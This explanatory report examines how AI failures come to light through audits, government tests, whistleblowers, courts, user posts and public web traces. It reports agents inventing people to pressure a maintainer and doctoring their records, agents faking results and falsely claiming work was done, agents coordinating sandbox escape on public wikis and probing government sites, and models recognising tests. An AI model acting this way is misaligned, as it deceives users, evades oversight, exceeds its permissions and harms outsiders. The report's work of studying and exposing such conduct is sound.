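Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Rechecking audits does little, for example, if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. The regulator could also fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, and no AI auditor has the backing of a regulator with similar powers.

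Pollution is also easier to audit than a model's behavior. Two engineers using the same method should get similar readings, whereas two AI auditors may disagree about whether an agent's shortcut was misconduct or good sense. A second team could still recheck some of the results by repeating a sample of the tasks on the same version of the model.

### When the auditor publishes names

Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator, but auditors can also report directly to the public. In 2018, an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) retested the products in August 2018 to see whether the publicity had made a difference.

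All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not named, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

The comparison has weaknesses. The first audit didn't include Amazon's and Kairos's products, so those products may also have improved, from a worse start. The researchers also didn't pick the named companies at random. But the named companies improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted, so the audit probably contributed a good deal to their improvement.

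This result is old and concerns a different kind of AI, but it is relevant to private deployment. The companies sold face analysis to other businesses through APIs, and few members of the public would have compared its error rates. But outsiders could audit it because anyone could buy access. They could do the same today with a language model sold through an API, though not with an insurer's internal tool or a model that its developer keeps to itself. Only the companies named in the audit seem to have made corrections, at least in those first months.

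### New York City's hiring audits

New York City tried to make publishing audit results routine. Since July 2023, employers have not been allowed to use certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit and notices to applicants, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The audit must be independent and less than a year old, and the employer must post a summary of it online.

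The audit's main calculation is an "impact ratio," the lower selection rate divided by the higher one. If a tool selects 25% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.84. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may then face a claim under other laws.

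For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audits from only 18 and notices from only 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgment. Each employer decides whether its tool does so, and two companies using the same tool on the same kind of applicant could disagree about whether the law applies.

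A longer search had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced each audit with the next, which erased the record needed to tell whether a tool was improving.

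Most of the published audits reported acceptable ratios, but Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could hide a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratio of 0.84 comes from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and that another 500 applicants didn't give their sex. If the tool selected 45 of the 300 women in that group and 60 of the 200 men, the true ratio would be 0.76. The audits also cover only race and sex, so they would not detect the age discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday.

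The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. When the staff tested the city's complaint line, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

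Better enforcement would help, but an audit can give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Fines run to $1,500 a day, or at most about $547,500 a year, and *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, so it has no commercial reason to please the developers whose models it tests. In July 2026 its staff set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorized action on the live internet, 19 times in all.

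| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions had harmed anyone.

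AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Some faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents would behave like this. Even the rate within the test is distorted, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

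Readers can work all this out because AISI published the number of runs, the models and the conditions, which most accounts of AI incidents leave out. AISI also described its own mistakes. It had no live monitoring designed for the test, and it hadn't reconsidered the risk of open internet access as models became more capable. Its general security systems detected the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and AISI published the report a week later.

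Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized the lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment good science and approved of the disclosure, but agreed that it should have been monitored.

Even a government evaluator sees less than the developer. AISI had only summaries of the models' reasoning, as Lowenstein Sandler notes, while Anthropic could read the full reasoning in its own investigation. AISI also can't fine a developer or order it to retrain a model. Its findings affect later models only if the developer chooses to act on them or publicity pressures it to.

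### Who pays, who chooses and what follows

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded outside evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who work inside a developer could find faults that never reach a customer. For example, they might have spotted sooner that GPT-5.6 Sol was leaving itself instructions to conceal mistakes.

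OpenAI chose the four assessors it signed up in November. A developer controls what an embedded evaluator can see, no matter who pays the evaluator, and if the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can narrow that access after an unwelcome report. An evaluator who wants to stay may therefore soften their findings, much as Gujarat's auditors did.

The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29 is weaker still. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press described the companies in its headline as agreeing to "self-police".

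California has started to regulate auditors. A law passed in September will create a public registry, and from January 2029 auditors must register before selling or carrying out any audit the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must not have financial or other ties that would compromise their independence, and the state can remove those who break the rules from the registry. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

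A second California law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of independent organizations to assess AI models from January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step toward future audit requirements, which seems right, because a registry can exclude bad auditors without requiring anyone to hire a good one.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees the results | What follows a bad finding |
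|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A central fund | Researchers, at random | The plant and the regulator | Possible fine or closure |
| New York City's hiring law | The employer | The employer | The public sees a summary | No duty to fix the tool |
| AISI's tests | British taxpayers | The government | The public, if AISI publishes | Publicity, but no penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | The developer | Depends on the agreement | No legal penalty |
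| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | No enforceable duty to publish | No legal penalty |
| California's registry | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | The audited company gets the report | Left to the company |

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but compulsory audits can still be unreliable. Gujarat's were mostly useless before the experiment. If companies in Illinois can choose and pay their own auditors, and no one rechecks the work, the state should expect many false passes.

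### Models that recognize a test

Even an honest auditor can be misled if a model recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for the human baseline. The study measured whether models could recognize tests when asked, not whether they behaved differently during them. Its models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at recognizing tests.

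Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent skips software tests on 10% of real jobs but never when it recognizes an audit. If an auditor gives it 30 jobs and it recognizes none of them as audits, the auditor has a 96% chance of catching it at least once. If it has an 80% chance of recognizing each job as an audit, the auditor's chance falls to about 45%, and an auditor who does catch it will probably underestimate how often it skips tests.

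Models also sometimes mistake real computer systems for simulations. In Anthropic's summer incidents, the models' reasoning leaned toward that belief. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the situation was fictional. An agent that takes more risks because it believes nothing is real would look worse in a test than in ordinary work. So an auditor who finds signs of evaluation awareness can't assume that the model behaves worse in ordinary work than it did in the test.

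Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on the road. Plant operators in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their pollution equipment just for those days, but the rechecks were unannounced. Auditors can check AI in a similar way by examining a random sample of real work after the model has done it. There is then no artificial test for the model to detect, and the auditors see the faults that customers encounter.

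### The gap between developers and deployers

The records of that real work mostly belong to the businesses that use the models, and the pledges and accord bind only AI companies. An auditor inside Anthropic can test Claude thoroughly without learning that an insurer's staff no longer read the files Claude summarizes. If the insurer has a zero-retention contract, Anthropic may not have the summaries either.

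New York City's law has the reverse problem, because it puts the duty on employers, most of whom lease their tools. *Null Compliance* notes that neither these employers nor their auditors typically have access to the supplier's model and training data, so they can measure a bias but not find its cause. A useful audit of a deployed system would need both the deployer's records and the developer's help. Lemieux and Abouzeid likewise divide responsibility for preventing agents' failures among developers, evaluators, operators and the platforms the agents reach.

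Nobody could audit every company that uses a popular model, but auditing a random sample would probably find a serious fault that many of them share. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model and 500 of them have a serious fault that an auditor would recognize. Auditors who visited 60 companies at random would have about a 95% chance of visiting at least one of the 500. If the fault lay in the model, the developer could correct it for everyone. If it lay in how each company had set up its own tool, the other affected companies would still need to hear about it, so the auditors would have to publish a description of the fault, even if they left out the company's name.

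## What can insiders, courts and outside investigators bring to light?

Audits and incident reports mostly rely on a company to open its records or describe its own failure. An employee, a court or an outside researcher can sometimes expose a failure the company would rather keep private. But employees have to be willing to talk, courts need a victim who can sue, and researchers need some trace of the failure outside the company.

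### Who exposed corporate frauds

Before estimating how much corporate fraud stays hidden, the same three economists studied how known cases came to light. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covered all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reportedly 216 cases. In a 2007 draft, they credited employees with exposing 19% of the frauds, industry regulators with 16%, and the media and auditors with 14% each. They credited the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American share markets, with only 6%.

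After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found slightly more than half of the cases that eventually came out, up from 35% before the Act. The law can therefore make such watchdogs more useful, but even then they missed nearly half of the cases.

The 19% covers only frauds that someone exposed, so it doesn't show how likely employees are to expose any given fraud. Business Ethics (2010) quotes the study's conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employer reportedly fired the person, pushed them out or changed their job significantly.

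The main exception was employees who could bring a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keeps part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that this reward increased detection without increasing frivolous suits. An employee who knew that an insurer was using a faulty model to overcharge Medicare might be able to bring a qui tam suit, but one whose company's AI agent misreads suppliers' bids could not, because the company is losing its own money.

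### Protection for AI workers

California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation for reporting safety concerns. It covers those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

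This leaves out most people who see AI fail at work. An insurer's claims handler doesn't work for a frontier developer, and a deleted database is rarely a catastrophe. SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected the Amazon employees who told the Financial Times about Kiro either, since they went to a newspaper and were reporting a 13-hour outage. An older California law protects employees of any company who report a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but many AI failures break no law.

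European protection is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. It protects employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants, at companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act within three months (sometimes six), or if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger.

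The directive still applies only to reports of suspected breaches of EU law. Because the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, an employee who finds that a hiring tool was badly tested may have no breach of those duties to report before December 2027, though they might be able to report a breach of data protection law.

### What confidentiality agreements still prevent

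A confidentiality agreement can't override these protections. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to block the reports it covers, and workers can't sign away their rights under the EU directive. American trade secret law also lets people disclose secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But an agreement can generally stop an American employee from telling journalists, customers or independent researchers about a fault that is merely embarrassing.

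In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. An open letter signed that June by 13 current and former employees of AI companies, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. SB 53 now fills part of that gap for the gravest risks, but not for everyday failures.

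Automation may also leave fewer witnesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurance tool wrongly refuses claims. If each of 40 claims handlers has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If the company automates the work and keeps four handlers, that chance falls to about 19%. This is only an inference. The remaining four might be able to see the whole pattern in the tool's logs, which none of the 40 could have done, and so each might be more likely to report it.

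### What courts open and close

American lawsuits can force a company to reveal records that no employee has leaked. In discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Either side can also subpoena companies outside the case, so a patient suing an insurer could seek records from the developer of the insurer's model. Companies that reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, including AI logs that they would otherwise delete within weeks.

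Normally, though, the claimant first needs a complaint that a judge finds plausible, and someone who doesn't know that an AI system acted will struggle to write one. Judges can also limit what the company hands over, as in the UnitedHealth case, and let it mark documents as confidential. The claimant's lawyers may then learn what went wrong without the public finding out.

The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI illustrates how far discovery can reach. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. That requirement lasted until September, and the company later had to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. But according to OpenAI, the order to keep logs didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero-retention contracts. The order therefore preserved far more evidence about public chat than about private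 deployment.

A settlement can end a case before the public sees the evidence. After Brooke Melton died in a crash in 2010, her family sued General Motors. Through the lawsuit, their lawyer and an engineer discovered that GM had changed a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number, which made the fault much harder to trace. GM settled confidentially in September 2013 and began recalling cars five months later. The lawsuit seems to have pushed GM to investigate, but drivers learned nothing from the settlement. A compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths.

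Arbitration can keep a dispute out of court. The arbitrator, a private decision-maker, usually allows less discovery than a judge, closes the hearing to the public and doesn't publish the decision. The Supreme Court has also let companies use arbitration clauses to stop people from bringing claims together, consumers since 2011 and employees since 2018, so each person may have to prove a pattern using only their own case.

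These clauses generally bind only people who agreed to them. A business that buys Claude from Anthropic has usually accepted arbitration, but the owner of a website that an agent breaks into has made no such agreement and can sue. Affected third parties may therefore be better able to bring a case in open court than the developer's customers, provided they find out whom to sue.

European courts have traditionally offered much less discovery, but a new EU product liability law lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The law applies to software, including AI, sold from December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and lost personal data, but not data used for business, so it wouldn't help a company like PocketOS.

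### What users post

Users post some evidence about private use themselves, so it can come to light without a whistleblower or a lawsuit. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched posts on X for signs of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer didn't intend. It also counted "scheming-related" behavior, in which an AI system disobeyed or concealed something, but not necessarily both.

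The researchers collected posts with images or links to shared chats from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026, then narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

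The study's summary overstates what the 183,420 posts are by calling them "transcripts". The first model had instructions to keep a post when in doubt, and fewer than one in 200 of the posts it kept reached the minimum score of 5. Many of the final 698 are still weak cases, as 516 scored 5 and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent wrote a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code.

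Two people rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is reasonably good, but 52 posts is a small sample for checking a system that judged 183,420.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Flagged posts rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion can't easily explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents could explain it, since OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during these months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they can't separate greater use from changes in reporting or in the models. They also can't always tell scheming from ordinary incompetence.

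The study is better evidence that private failures can become public at all. In one incident, a coding agent twice told a user it had saved their files when it hadn't, and the data was lost. In another, an agent faked the results of a repair and told the user it did this "so you'd stop being angry". Both failures were hard to notice, like skipping a software test and reporting that it passed. The users were free to post what they found. Conventional databases recorded only a small fraction of the incidents.

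The study provides little evidence about AI use that nobody posts online. It notes that professional developers may have to keep transcripts confidential and that less technical users may not recognize a problem. X also overrepresents technology workers. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than 698, but only AI developers' internal data could show by how much.

As more work moves inside companies, the number of AI failures that people post publicly could fall even while the total number of failures rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that failures double from 1,000 to 2,000 a month while the share that people post falls from 4% to 1%. The number of posted failures would fall from 40 to 20 a month.

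### Traces on public websites

In late August 2026, researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched for signs of unauthorized agents and found them on DseWiki, the German programmers' site. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves. A moderator had started deleting the pages in June, but the public learned of the activity only on September 4, when the researchers and two colleagues published their report.

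The researchers had to work out whose agents these were. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters report, about half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the wiki afterwards. Each clue was weak by itself, since an agent could have made up its name and many companies use that cloud, but together they were fairly persuasive.

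OpenAI first said it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen. A day after publication, it acknowledged on X that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. Two insiders said OpenAI had known for weeks, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, another account of the Reuters report. Four more said that attempts to widen the internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

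Volunteers then found more sites. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, his group soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, one of them a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consisted of a handful of posts. Much of the evidence had not been independently confirmed, and nobody could link most of the sites to a company.

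Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security problems. AI agents had been using the service to reach pages they couldn't open directly. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts to hack public data providers. Transluce linked two of them to the agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged, based on shared targets, methods and timing. None appeared to have succeeded, but the records were incomplete. The agents had been looking up ordinary statistics, so a search limited to hacking tests would have missed these attempts.

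A week later, Transluce reported that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on June 17, including one crude, failed attempt to get around its filters. More than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those matched a question about school counselors from a published test of web research. Transluce was less sure about similar attempts on Canada's national archive and did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*).

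| Outside finding | What OpenAI had confirmed by the end of September |
|---|---|
| Message board on DseWiki | Its agents were responsible |
| Attempted hack of an Australian health statistics site | Its agents had entered Australian government websites, probably including this incident |
| Attempted hack of the Department of Education site | Still investigating |
| Attempts on Canada's national archive | No known confirmation |

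OpenAI confirmed two other cases in which its agents reached government data. According to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*, the agents read public information on two SEC websites and used credentials they found online to get public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had reached non-public SEC information.

The discoveries seem to have changed what OpenAI discloses. After the wiki report, the company said it needed to expand its disclosure practices, and on September 16 it published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI's September 25 statement still generally withheld the names of the organizations it had notified, although those organizations were free to identify themselves.

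Attribution is still the weak point of this method. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists three volunteer posts from October, and two of them give the model and operator as unknown. The third names models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok, so agents from other developers also leave traces. Better isolation of test environments would prevent much of the harm to outsiders, but it would also remove the traces they use to discover misbehavior.

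### What each route needs

| Route | What it needs | What usually blocks it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | A witness who understands the failure and will take the risk | Confidentiality agreements, fear of dismissal | Internal messages, and what managers knew |
| Courts | A victim who knows enough to sue and hasn't agreed to arbitration | Arbitration, settlements, protective orders | Company records and testimony under oath |
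| Users' posts | A user who notices the failure and is free to post it | Confidentiality, or no one checking the work | What the model did in one case |
| Outside investigators | Activity on a system that outsiders can inspect | Closed networks, deleted records | What agents did, though often not whose they were |

Disclosure through one route can lead to disclosure through another. In the nH Predict case, the first news story prompted employees to come forward with documents, and a lawsuit followed. At DseWiki, public traces gave reporters something specific to ask insiders about. A failure that leaves no outside trace can still come to light this way, but only if someone has a reason to start asking about it.
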